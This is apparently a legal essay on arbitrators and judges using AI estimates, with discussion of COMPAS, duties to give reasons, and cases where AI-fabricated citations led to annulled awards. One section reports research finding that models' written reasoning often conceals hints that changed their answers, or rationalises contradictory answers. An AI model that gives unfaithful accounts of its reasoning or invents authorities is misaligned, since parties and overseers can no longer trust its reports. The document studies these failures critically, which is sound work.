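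How to read the experiment depends on how much discretion the law gives the judge. Being moved by an appealing defendant is a mistake when a rule settles the answer, but when the law calls for mercy or a fair sum for humiliation, a decision-maker who can't respond to the person's circumstances will do the job badly. The hotel's loss is much closer to the first kind of question. Choosing between two honest occupancy studies still takes judgement that no rule supplies, but sympathy shouldn't be part of it. One experiment with 31 judges and a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed can't show how often sympathy affects real awards.

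Later work has focused on consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that the models' sentences varied significantly less than those of the retired judges in the same two cases, one of rape and one of violence. That supports the noise argument, and defendants have good reason to want consistency. But some of the variation among the judges may have been reasonable disagreement about how to punish these crimes, which a model would hide by always giving similar answers. A consistent tool will also overstate every small hotel's loss if the hotels it uses for comparison are too large, whereas different arbitrators' errors partly cancel out over many cases.

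Neither experiment tested what happens when judges can consult the model. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial in Pakistan that did, though not for damages. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. District courts with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly.

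A slight fall in appeals is weak evidence about accuracy, and the trial did not measure whether any sum of money was right. Its findings on training may be more useful to an arbitrator. Judges who learned how to use the assistant shifted from open-ended legal questions whose answers were harder to verify to limited tasks such as improving a text. Asking a damages tool which items of loss it included is also a limited task, because the arbitrator can check the answer against the claim.

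### When to override the tool

In the bail studies, most overrides of a well-tested tool seem to add error when the aim is to predict a single outcome, which is a reason not to override one on instinct. The studies don't show that people should always follow the tool, since some judges did better than it, and relying on the Dane County tool alone would have led to too much cash bail. An override most plausibly helps when the person has relevant information that the tool lacks.

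The weaker judges also used information that the tool lacked, and they probably thought it was relevant. Arbitrators therefore need a better test than their own confidence. They should be able to identify a fact in the record that the tool missed or got wrong, and say roughly how many dollars it is worth. They should also ask whether they would accept the same reasoning if it moved the award in the other direction.

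The difference in the number of rooms passes this test. If the tool had used 60-room hotels and returned a figure that was too low, the arbitrator would have rejected it for the same reason. An impression that the hotel's managers were unreliable would fail, unless the evidence showed that poor management would have reduced bookings. The same test applies when the arbitrator moves towards the tool, as with the restaurant. Otherwise the arbitrator could easily follow the estimate for weaker reasons than those required to reject it.

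Sometimes the arbitrator will find no explanation for a large gap. If the tool did badly on small hotels in testing, they can reasonably ignore its estimate. If it did well on hotels like this one, the arbitrator may have made a mistake they can't see, so they should show the parties' experts both calculations and ask what accounts for the difference. If nobody can explain it, the arbitrator should keep the figure that the evidence supports, because the hotel has to prove its loss and can't do so with an estimate its own expert can't explain.

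## Writing reasons the decision-maker can defend

The arbitrator has settled on $1,014,000 and must now give reasons for that sum in the award. The private note was only a reminder of which inputs to check, but these reasons have to show the contractor why it owes the money. They may also have to satisfy a court that never heard the evidence.

### What adequate reasons require

One influential test comes from a dispute over lost profits. In 1971 Maritime International Nominees Establishment (MINE) agreed with Guinea to set up a company to ship the country's bauxite. The company never carried any, and in 1974 Guinea gave the work to another carrier, Afrobulk. An arbitral tribunal found that Guinea had broken the agreement and awarded MINE about $12.2 million in lost profits and interest. Guinea asked to have the award annulled under the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment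 Disputes (ICSID), which administers arbitrations between foreign investors and states.

An ICSID committee held in *Maritime International Nominees Establishment v. Government of Guinea* (1989) that reasons are sufficient if a reader can follow how the tribunal went "from Point A. to Point B." and on to its conclusion, even if it made a mistake of fact or law. Contradictory or frivolous reasons are not sufficient.

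The tribunal's reasons on damages failed this lenient test. It had rejected MINE's two main calculations as too speculative, partly because the company had never earned a profit. It then made its own projection, assuming that an arrangement like Afrobulk's, at 50 cents a ton, could have lasted ten years, even though Afrobulk had dissolved before its two-year agreement ended. The tribunal also ignored Guinea's argument that the contract limited damages to one year. The committee held that if the tribunal thought this argument was wrong, it had to explain why. The committee annulled the damages but let the finding of breach stand. MINE took the damages question to a new tribunal, and the parties then settled, according to the Swiss Arbitration Association (2021).

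An arbitrator who uses an AI estimate could easily repeat the tribunal's mistake. Suppose the hotel's arbitrator rejects an expert's forecast on the ground that nobody can predict a new hotel's bookings, then adopts a tool's figure that depends on the same kind of forecast. Adopting that figure contradicts the reason for rejecting the expert's forecast, however well the tool did in testing.

ICSID committees still annul awards on this ground. Daily Jus' *Failure to State Reasons as a Freestanding Ground for Full Annulment* (2026) reports that one committee annulled an entire award in a case against The Gambia because the majority had not given reasons for its decision on jurisdiction. The ICSID rules don't apply to the hotel dispute because it is an ordinary commercial arbitration. In many places, the parties could even agree to do without reasons. But an arbitrator who has to give reasons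 should at least be able to meet ICSID's test.

English courts require somewhat more of judges. *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), summarised in *Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*, requires a judge to identify the issues vital to the conclusion and explain how they were resolved, but not to mention every factor that carried weight.

A related case, *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), concerned a judge who preferred one side's experts without explaining why. The Court of Appeal reaffirmed *Flannery* in July 2025, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In the hotel case, the two occupancy studies are the vital issue. If the award stated a preference for one of them without giving reasons, the contractor would be able to appeal only against the result.

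*Baker v. Canada* (1999) extended the duty to give reasons to some administrative decisions. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican mother with four Canadian-born children, had asked to stay in the country on humanitarian grounds. An officer refused without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that a decision this important required written reasons, but it accepted a junior officer's notes as those reasons. In the notes, the junior officer called the case a "catastrophy" and complained about the burden on the welfare system. The Court overturned the refusal, partly because the notes created a reasonable apprehension of bias.

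The notes helped Baker because they were unguarded. If the officers had asked a chatbot to write a courteous explanation afterwards, it would probably have left out the remarks that won the appeal.

### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered how a judge may explain a sentence after seeing an algorithm's output. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

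The judge sentencing Loomis received a report with scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's risk assessment tool. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar histories and gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, but the prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

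Loomis objected that he could not check the scores' accuracy, because Northpointe treats its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret. The court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could verify the 21 listed questions and answers, such as the one recording 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong.

This answers only half of the objection, because a defendant who confirms the 12 arrests still can't argue that COMPAS gives arrests too much weight, and the judge can't assess that either. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

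The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Any report containing them must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
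- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS uses a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

### Does the rule prevent reliance or hide it?

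The *Loomis* case gives some reason to doubt the rule about independent factors. At sentencing, the judge named the risk assessment among the reasons for refusing probation. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced the other factors. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight".

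The judge may have been right, but people find it hard to know what they would have decided without a number they have already seen, and a judge defending a sentence has a reason to believe the number made no difference. The judge also considered only what the sentence would have been without any scores. If low scores would have led to probation, the high ones mattered, and the judgment does not address that possibility.

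The other factors were not fully independent of the COMPAS scores, either. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so Loomis's record counted twice, once directly and once through the scores. The judge may have thought the scores confirmed the record, when they were partly based on it.

A sentence therefore passes the rule's test if the other factors could support it, even if they did not produce it. Most sentencing judges can point to a serious crime or a bad record, so the test is easy to pass. The rule may also encourage judges not to mention a risk score they have used. Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defence would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Sayn saw much the same incentive in the French rulings on tables.

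A separate concurring opinion tried to tighten the rule by letting judges "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The distinction makes more sense if considering a score means letting it prompt a second look at the evidence, as the hotel's arbitrator did. Otherwise, there is little point in considering something that can't affect the result. Abrahamson made a more practical proposal, which was to require judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. A judge who has to explain why a national sample suits a Wisconsin defendant must at least think about it, whereas a judge given a standard warning can skip it.

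The rule should work better for damages than for criminal sentences. A serious crime and a long record are compatible with many sentences, so a reader can't tell what the score added. The hotel's evidence has to lead to a particular sum, so the arbitrator can delete every line about the tool from the draft award and see whether the rest still leads to $1,014,000. If what remains shows only that the hotel suffered "a substantial loss", the number came from the tool.

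An arbitrator could still cheat by choosing an occupancy rate to match the tool's estimate and then searching the expert reports for support. The note the arbitrator wrote before seeing the estimate is better evidence that this didn't happen than anything in the award.

### Why a model's explanation cannot stand in for reasons

Suppliers increasingly offer explanations of their tools' estimates, but these may not solve the secrecy problem. Many statistical tools can list feature weights, which show how much each piece of information contributed to an estimate. Suppose another tool, trained on past awards, starts from an average of $900,000, then adds $150,000 for the length of the delay and $100,000 because a large law firm represents the owner, for a prediction of $1,150,000.

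No rule of law makes a contractor pay $100,000 more because of the owner's choice of lawyer. The $150,000 for delay is not a reason either, because it reflects a pattern in other awards, not a finding about what this hotel lost. Both figures may still describe the tool accurately, and the law firm may help it predict awards if owners with large losses tend to hire large firms.

A language model's explanation is harder to resist because it reads like a judgment. It may cite the occupancy studies, compare their weight and end with an estimate of 60%. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Several experiments in 2025 found that explanations often weren't.

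In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length and apparent care are poor signs that an explanation is faithful. In a damages case, the amount claimed could work like the hint, raising the estimate without appearing in the explanation.

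*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tested models without planted hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The paper reports this kind of rationalisation at rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

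The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ so much because the experiments tested for different faults. A model can avoid contradicting itself and still fail to mention what influenced it. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better on both tests. An arbitrator can try a version of the second test by asking a tool, in separate conversations, why 60% occupancy is too high and why it is too low. If the answers are equally persuasive, neither is much evidence about the hotel.

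Better models could make explanations more faithful, but this would solve only part of the problem. A completely faithful explanation of the $1,800,000 would be that the tool compared this hotel with hotels that have 178 rooms on average. That would be useful to the arbitrator as a reason to reject the figure. Even an accurate account of what happened inside the model can't justify an award unless the evidence and the law support it.

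### Justification by the court that decides

Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, offers one reason why an award can't simply adopt a model's explanation, even one that is faithful and legally sound. Courts exercise much of their power through public justification, and people usually regard a decision as fully legitimate only if the court that made it has justified it adequately. Unexplained rulings are unsettling because the court itself has not offered a good argument, even though the winning party or a law professor could often invent one. On this view, the arbitrator has to put forward a good argument for $1,014,000, even if one already exists elsewhere.

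Re accepts that judges don't write everything they sign. Law clerks draft most American opinions, and judges borrow from the parties' briefs. Re calls such texts "ratified rationalizations", justifications that someone else wrote and the judge later endorsed. Re also describes Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge who asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the resulting paragraph in a judgment. That seems harmless, because Birss already knew what the paragraph should say and could vouch for every sentence. But an arbitrator who asked a chatbot why one occupancy study was better than the other would be relying on it for the judgement as well as the wording.

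Courts may be stricter about authorship than Re's account implies. Blake (2026) reports in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* that the Quebec court in the *ARIHQ* case treated writing the reasons as itself a task the arbitrator could not delegate.

### Human reasons composed afterwards

A sceptic could reply that the reasons people give are often no more faithful than a model's. In an experiment published in 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Most people did not notice, and many explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen. Judges may likewise reach a result by instinct and find the arguments later. If reasons are only justifications made up afterwards, a model could write them faster and perhaps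 better.

The objection is right about psychology, but reasons also commit the writer to a position. If the arbitrator writes that nearby new hotels are the best guide to the first four months, the contractor can insist on the same approach wherever it lowers the award. The tribunal in MINE's case had committed itself to rejecting speculative projections, and the committee could hold it to that without knowing what any arbitrator had thought. A chatbot makes no such commitment when it gives a principle, and it may give a different one the next day.

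Giving reasons also makes someone answerable for the decision. The hotel's arbitrator accepted the appointment, signs the award and may have to defend a professional reputation because of it. People can be responsible for the arguments they put forward even when they are mistaken about their own motives.

An arbitrator who signs a chatbot's text after checking it line by line would still be committed to the reasons and answerable for them. But an arbitrator who leaves the writing to a chatbot misses the chance to discover a mistake while writing. Alexi's *The process of writing reasoned reasons for decision* quotes a Canadian judgment on the judges' saying "sometimes it just won't write", which means that a judge tried to justify an instinct and couldn't.

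In the hotel case, an arbitrator trying to justify $1,800,000 would have to write down how many room-nights the hotel would have sold. Even a full hotel could not have earned that much from its rooms, so the arbitrator would be unable to write the justification. A chatbot asked to defend the same figure might produce a smooth paragraph about market conditions without mentioning room-nights. Re expects AI to make such failed attempts at justification rarer, because it can make even a weak position sound plausible.

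The arbitrator should therefore draft the passage on quantum personally and treat the figure as provisional until the passage is finished. AI could then help by criticizing the draft. Re imagines a rule requiring an AI-written dissent for every opinion, which would be most valuable where one person decides and no colleague can object. Where the rules and the parties allow it, the hotel's arbitrator could ask a tool for the contractor's best objections to the draft, then check each one against the record.

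### Two ways to write the award

Here is one way the arbitrator might explain an award based on the tool's figure:

> The Tribunal obtained an estimate of the Claimant's lost profit, $1,800,000, from an AI system that has performed well in independent tests. The Tribunal sent the estimate to both parties for comment. The Respondent criticised it but did not show that any other figure was more reliable. Having considered all the evidence, including the occupancy studies, the Tribunal sees no sufficient reason to depart from the estimate and awards the Claimant $1,800,000.

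The reasons in this passage are inadequate, even though it discloses the tool and the parties had a chance to comment. The arbitrator used the estimate as a default, so the contractor lost because it could not disprove a number. The arbitrator says they considered all the evidence but doesn't explain what they made of any of it, so neither side learns which occupancy study was better or why.

None of the steps in the arbitrator's reasoning concerns this hotel's profit, and the arbitrator has not explained how to reconcile the sum with the evidence. Even if the hotel had been full every night and its restaurant profit had risen in proportion, it would have earned only $1,690,000. A lenient reviewer might still pass the award under the ICSID test, because a reader can follow the steps from the tool's reliability to its answer.

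The second passage adds some invented details about the experts:

> The Claimant's expert estimated occupancy at 60% from the first four months of three new hotels of similar size nearby. The Respondent's expert estimated 50% from five older hotels, but accepted in cross-examination that two of them had closed some floors for repairs. The Tribunal prefers the first estimate because it is based on new hotels that could sell all their rooms. At 60% occupancy, the 100-room hotel would have sold 7,200 room-nights in 120 days and earned $1,440,000 at $200 each. Subtracting variable costs of 40% leaves $864,000. The Claimant's accountant also proved a lost restaurant profit of $150,000, which cross-examination did not weaken. The evidence does not show that the hotel saved wages or that guests postponed their stays. The loss is therefore $1,014,000. After reaching a provisional figure of $864,000,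 the Tribunal consulted an AI estimate of $1,800,000, on which both parties could comment. Because of the difference, the Tribunal reread the claim and found that it had overlooked the restaurant. It gives the AI estimate no weight as evidence of the loss because the system's comparison hotels had 178 rooms on average.

This passage resolves the vital issue and gives a reason that the contractor can challenge. Every input comes from the record. Without the last paragraph, the first two would still lead to $1,014,000.

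The contractor might complain that the tool cost it $150,000, but the passage shows that the change rests on the accountant's evidence. Admitting that the estimate prompted the change is also more honest than saying it had no influence.

Good reasons don't guarantee a correct award. Perhaps the three new hotels had unusually good locations, and 50% was nearer the truth. If so, the contractor can at least see from the reasons which step to dispute.

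### An estimate that the arbitrator saw and rejected

If the estimate had led to no correction and the award had stayed at $864,000, the arbitrator could argue that there was nothing to report. Reasons explain the result, and *English v Emery* does not require judges to list everything that crossed their minds. Mentioning the tool would also give the losing party something to attack. The contractor might claim that the high number had pulled the award upwards, and the hotel might claim that the arbitrator had dismissed good evidence.

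If a party relied on the estimate, the arbitrator has to address it. The committee in MINE's case held that arbitrators must explain why they reject an important argument. Two sentences may be enough to explain, for example, that the tool's comparison hotels were too large and that nobody adjusted for the difference.

Whether a rejected estimate must be disclosed is a harder question when the arbitrator obtained it. California's new duty applies to arbitrators who *rely* on AI information from outside the record, so one who sincerely rejected a figure might not have to disclose it. But that would also exempt arbitrators who were influenced by the figure without knowing it.

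It is therefore better to mention the AI estimate briefly, along with the arbitrator's provisional figure and the reason for rejecting the estimate. Courts could encourage this by treating the mention as harmless when the remaining reasons support the sum awarded. If courts annulled awards merely because arbitrators admitted looking at an estimate, arbitrators would learn not to disclose it.

An arbitrator who has looked at an estimate without telling the parties should tell them before signing the award and give them time to respond, even if this causes delay.

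## How a reviewing court tells help from delegation

Suppose the contractor asks a court to set the hotel award aside, arguing that a machine made the decision. The court can't see how the arbitrator thought. It has only the award, the record and whatever the contractor has found out, and in most countries it may not review whether $1,014,000 was the right sum. Judges faced this problem long before AI, when losing parties complained that a secretary had written the award or that a judge had copied the winner's arguments.

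### Secretaries and assistants

Many tribunals employ a secretary to organise documents, research the law or prepare drafts. In *P v Q* (2017), the chairman of a London tribunal meant to ask the secretary for a reaction to a party's latest letter, but accidentally emailed the question to lawyers in the case. One side asked the English High Court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left too much to the chairman and the secretary.

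Mr Justice Popplewell rejected the challenge. Each arbitrator must exercise personal, independent judgement and take reasonable care in reaching the decision, but can still do both after hearing a secretary's opinion. Popplewell nevertheless thought it best not to ask secretaries for their views on the merits. In an earlier ruling in the same dispute, he had also refused to make the arbitrators hand over their communications with the secretary, which left the challenger with little evidence beyond the stray email.

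The Yukos litigation tested how much of an award a tribunal's assistant may write. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos more than $50 billion. Russia tried to have the awards annulled, arguing in part that the tribunal's assistant had billed more hours than any arbitrator and, according to a linguist Russia hired, had written much of the text. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2020. It reasoned that even if the assistant had drafted large parts of the awards, the arbitrators could adopt the words as their own, and that who wrote a passage did not show who had made the decision in it. The Dutch Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place in 2021.

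On this approach, an arbitrator does not delegate anything merely by looking at an AI estimate. The Dutch ruling is lenient, though, because arbitrators who adopt someone else's draft miss the discipline of writing their own reasons.

### Copied reasons

*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013) concerned a baby who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge found for the family in a judgment of 368 paragraphs, 321 of them copied almost word for word from the family's written submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to set aside the judgment because of the copying. Courts presume that judges do their job, so the challengers had to show that a reasonable person would think the judge had not considered the issues independently. The judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, which suggested independent consideration. The Court overturned part of the finding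 on liability because of ordinary errors unrelated to the copying.

In the English case *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), about 94% of the words in a judgment on spread-betting debts came from the winning side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly disapproved of the copying but upheld the judgment, because the judge's few additions dealt with the losing side's main arguments. Sir Stephen Sedley said computers had made it tempting to copy this way and very easy to expose it.

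In *DJP v DJO* (2025), by contrast, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an arbitral award because a fair-minded observer would suspect that the tribunal had not approached the case with an open mind. The three arbitrators had to decide whether a rise in Indian minimum wages entitled a railway contractor to more money. The tribunal's president was also sitting in two related arbitrations with different arbitrators, and at least 212 of the award's 451 paragraphs came from the awards in those cases. The copied passages included arguments that nobody had made in this case and terms from the wrong contract.

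The origin of the copied text mattered more to these results than the amount. The Singapore award had the smallest share of copied text, 47% of its paragraphs, compared with 87% of the paragraphs in *Cojocaru* and 94% of the words in *Crinion*. But the Canadian and English judges copied submissions that the losing side had already seen and answered. The Singapore tribunal copied from cases that these parties had taken no part in, and two of its three members had not heard those cases either.

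An estimate based on past awards has the same weakness as the Singapore award, because it relies on material from other people's disputes. The tool in the hotel case used data from hotels with an average of 178 rooms, and the contractor could not have known this unless the arbitrator disclosed it. A chatbot's comparison of the two occupancy studies is more like the copied submissions, since both sides have already argued about the studies, but it may still include facts from the model's training.

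### *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*

Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court had to apply these ideas to generative AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a company that runs a care home in Montreal, wanted about C$1.2 million from the local health authority for 23 months in which its beds were available but it was not paid. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Their agreement allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement. Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, about two and a half years late by the authority's calculation.

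The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten. In August 2025, after half a day of argument, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties from setting their own limitation periods. Sheehan rejected this because a court may not annul an award for an error of law, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days. A careful arbitrator could therefore have reached the same result using real authorities.

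Second, they argued that they had not received the procedure they agreed to, because the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to an AI tool. As evidence, they pointed to the arbitrator's footnotes, which cited a law article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and a legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. The arbitrator had claimed that it showed a tribunal accepting a 30-day limit set by contract, but a real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code.

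The health authority replied that the court needed to hear from an expert before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan disagreed. In a civil case, the applicants only had to show that the arbitrator had more likely than not used AI, and they had proved that the decisions did not exist by searching for their numbers.

The false authorities were also the only ones the arbitrator had relied on. All the other cases appeared in summaries of the parties' positions. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated the authority to decide and abandoned the task of reviewing the result. The court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

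Sheehan still allowed arbitrators to use research assistants and clerks and to consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. The health authority had cited rulings that upheld immigration decisions made with the help of Chinook, a program based on Excel. Sheehan distinguished those rulings because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made each decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook only displays information and contains no AI or decision-making algorithm.

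Paragraphs 117 to 119 of Sheehan limit the ruling. A court will not set aside an award just because it contains a wrong reference or because the arbitrator drafted it with AI. The court has to weigh how serious the breach was, how far it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award, so it might excuse minimal use of AI, or use on a minor issue. On an appeal or a review for reasonableness, a court might even uphold the decision despite the breach if the decision contained no error or was reasonable, but the court in Sheehan did not have to decide that point.

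Light review usually protects awards, but it can also make a procedural fault harder to cure. An appeal court can examine the merits and uphold a correct decision despite a flawed process. A court asked to annul an award can't do this, because it may not examine the merits.

### Whether false citations prove delegation

Sheehan's reasoning has three steps. The authorities don't exist, so an AI tool probably produced them. They remained in the award, so the arbitrator probably never checked them. The arbitrator therefore delegated the decision.

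The first two steps are convincing, because a person may misremember a case but rarely invents five authorities with reference numbers. The third step is weaker. The arbitrator might have read the agreement, seen that the notice was years late, decided to dismiss the claim and only then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. That would be seriously careless, but the arbitrator would still have made the decision. The judgment contains no explanation from the arbitrator that could settle whether this happened.

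The finding is easier to defend if writing the reasons is part of the arbitrator's job. The parties' legal argument concerned the Civil Code, and every authority the arbitrator used to answer it was fictitious. Nobody appears to have worked out why the law allowed the claim to be dismissed. The evidence shows that the arbitrator left the legal reasoning to a machine, but not that the machine determined the outcome.

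Commentators disagree about how far the ruling goes. Sookman, who writes on technology law, treats the invented authorities as the "smoking gun" in a case where AI had effectively decided the dispute. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a short case note, reads the ruling as requiring arbitrators to remain personally responsible for their reasoning and authorities, without banning AI. This narrower reading fits paragraph 117 better.

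Sheehan's finding that the breach had probably affected the outcome is also debatable. Sheehan reasoned that a closer check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider, but the court's own account of the law suggests that real cases would have supported the dismissal. Still, an arbitrator in another dispute over the same issue had reached the opposite conclusion, so the result was not inevitable. The safer ground for annulment is probably that the parties had paid for one person's reasoning and had not received it.

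### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

John LaPaglia, a buyer of computer games, claimed in an AAA arbitration that the games company Valve had raised prices by abusing a monopoly. The arbitrator heard his claim together with 22 other people's and ruled for Valve. Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California on LaPaglia's behalf to annul the award, arguing in part that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

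The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator received the last brief on 23 December 2024 and issued the award, 29 pages by the petition's count, 15 days later. According to the petition, the arbitrator had mentioned wanting to finish before a trip to the Galapagos and had described using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award contained uncited statements about the game Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and Chinese competition, none of which LaPaglia's lawyers could find in the record.

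None of this proves much about who decided the case. A person can write 29 pages in 15 days, and people who use ChatGPT for a club article don't necessarily use it for an award. The weakest evidence was ChatGPT's answer when a law clerk gave it the paragraph about Roblox and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. It said the awkward and repetitive wording suggested AI.

An answer like this is hard to interpret even if the checker is fairly accurate. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 awards, and a checker flags 90% of those and 20% of the 900 that people wrote. It will flag 90 AI awards and 180 human ones, so people will have written two-thirds of the awards it flags. Nobody had shown that ChatGPT was even this accurate. The footnotes in *ARIHQ* were much better evidence, because a human writer would hardly ever produce them and anyone could check them.

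The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* quotes Valve's reply, in which Valve pointed out that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own counsel in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations. The petition attributed a sentence on delegation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The sentence seems to come from a later editor's note, which a legal AI platform had reproduced with the case.

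The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over such petitions. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), the judge could not base jurisdiction on the federal antitrust claims in the underlying dispute. The remaining basis for jurisdiction required more than $75,000 at stake, and the dispute, which was over the price of some computer games, did not reach that sum.

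LaPaglia might have had a better argument about Roblox without mentioning AI. Relying on facts outside the record is unfair to the parties wherever the facts come from, and it is easier to prove than delegation. Even so, an American court might not have annulled the award for that reason.

### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

The other American case, over a judge's orders, went to an appeal court that could examine the legal reasoning. Teachers, parents and students had challenged a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public education, and District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked it on 20 July 2025.

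*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes the errors in the order, which named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The order also attributed to the law four phrases that aren't in it, cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record, and claimed without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

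The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order without explanation, removed the original from public view and called the inaccuracies "clerical". In a letter that October, prompted by questions from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to prepare a draft, which chambers issued by mistake before the usual review. The judge said that "clerical" referred to a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning.

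In August 2025 Wingate issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order. The corrected order still cited a 1974 appeals court decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. Reporters at Mississippi Today had looked for the case in July and failed to find it.

The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Brewer (2026), in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, reports that one judge asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision. On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to assign the case to a different judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

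The court thought the legal analysis was badly wrong whoever had produced it, so it did not need to find that Wingate had delegated anything, and it might well have overturned the injunction even if the citations had been genuine. The invented material mattered more to the decision to assign a new judge. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the court's reasons. Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, and any judge embarrassed in this way might be tempted to prove that the first answer had been right. The court also thought that sending the case back to the same judge would damage public respect for the judiciary, and that reassigning it was worth the extra cost.

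Wingate's account may be accurate, because a clerk can put false facts into a draft after the judge has sincerely decided to block the law. But the judge in *Loomis* also said the result would have been the same without the disputed material, and such a claim is hard to verify afterwards. Wingate would have been more convincing if the replacement order had set out the genuine evidence and shown that it was enough.

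### What the courts look for

| Case | Where the help came from | Evidence about the decision-maker's own work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P v Q* | A secretary | A stray email did not show that the arbitrators had stopped judging for themselves | Challenge failed |
| Yukos | An assistant's drafting | The arbitrators had adopted the text as their own | Challenge failed |
| *Cojocaru* | One side's submissions | The judge had rejected some of them | Challenge based on copying failed |
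| *Crinion* | One side's submissions | The judge had answered the other side's main points | Challenge failed |
| *DJP v DJO* | Awards in other cases | The award contained arguments and contract terms from those cases | Award annulled |
| *ARIHQ* | Probably generative AI | All the supporting authorities were false | Award annulled |
| *Jackson Federation* | A clerk using generative AI | The judge never explained why the order stood without the false facts | Injunction vacated, new judge |

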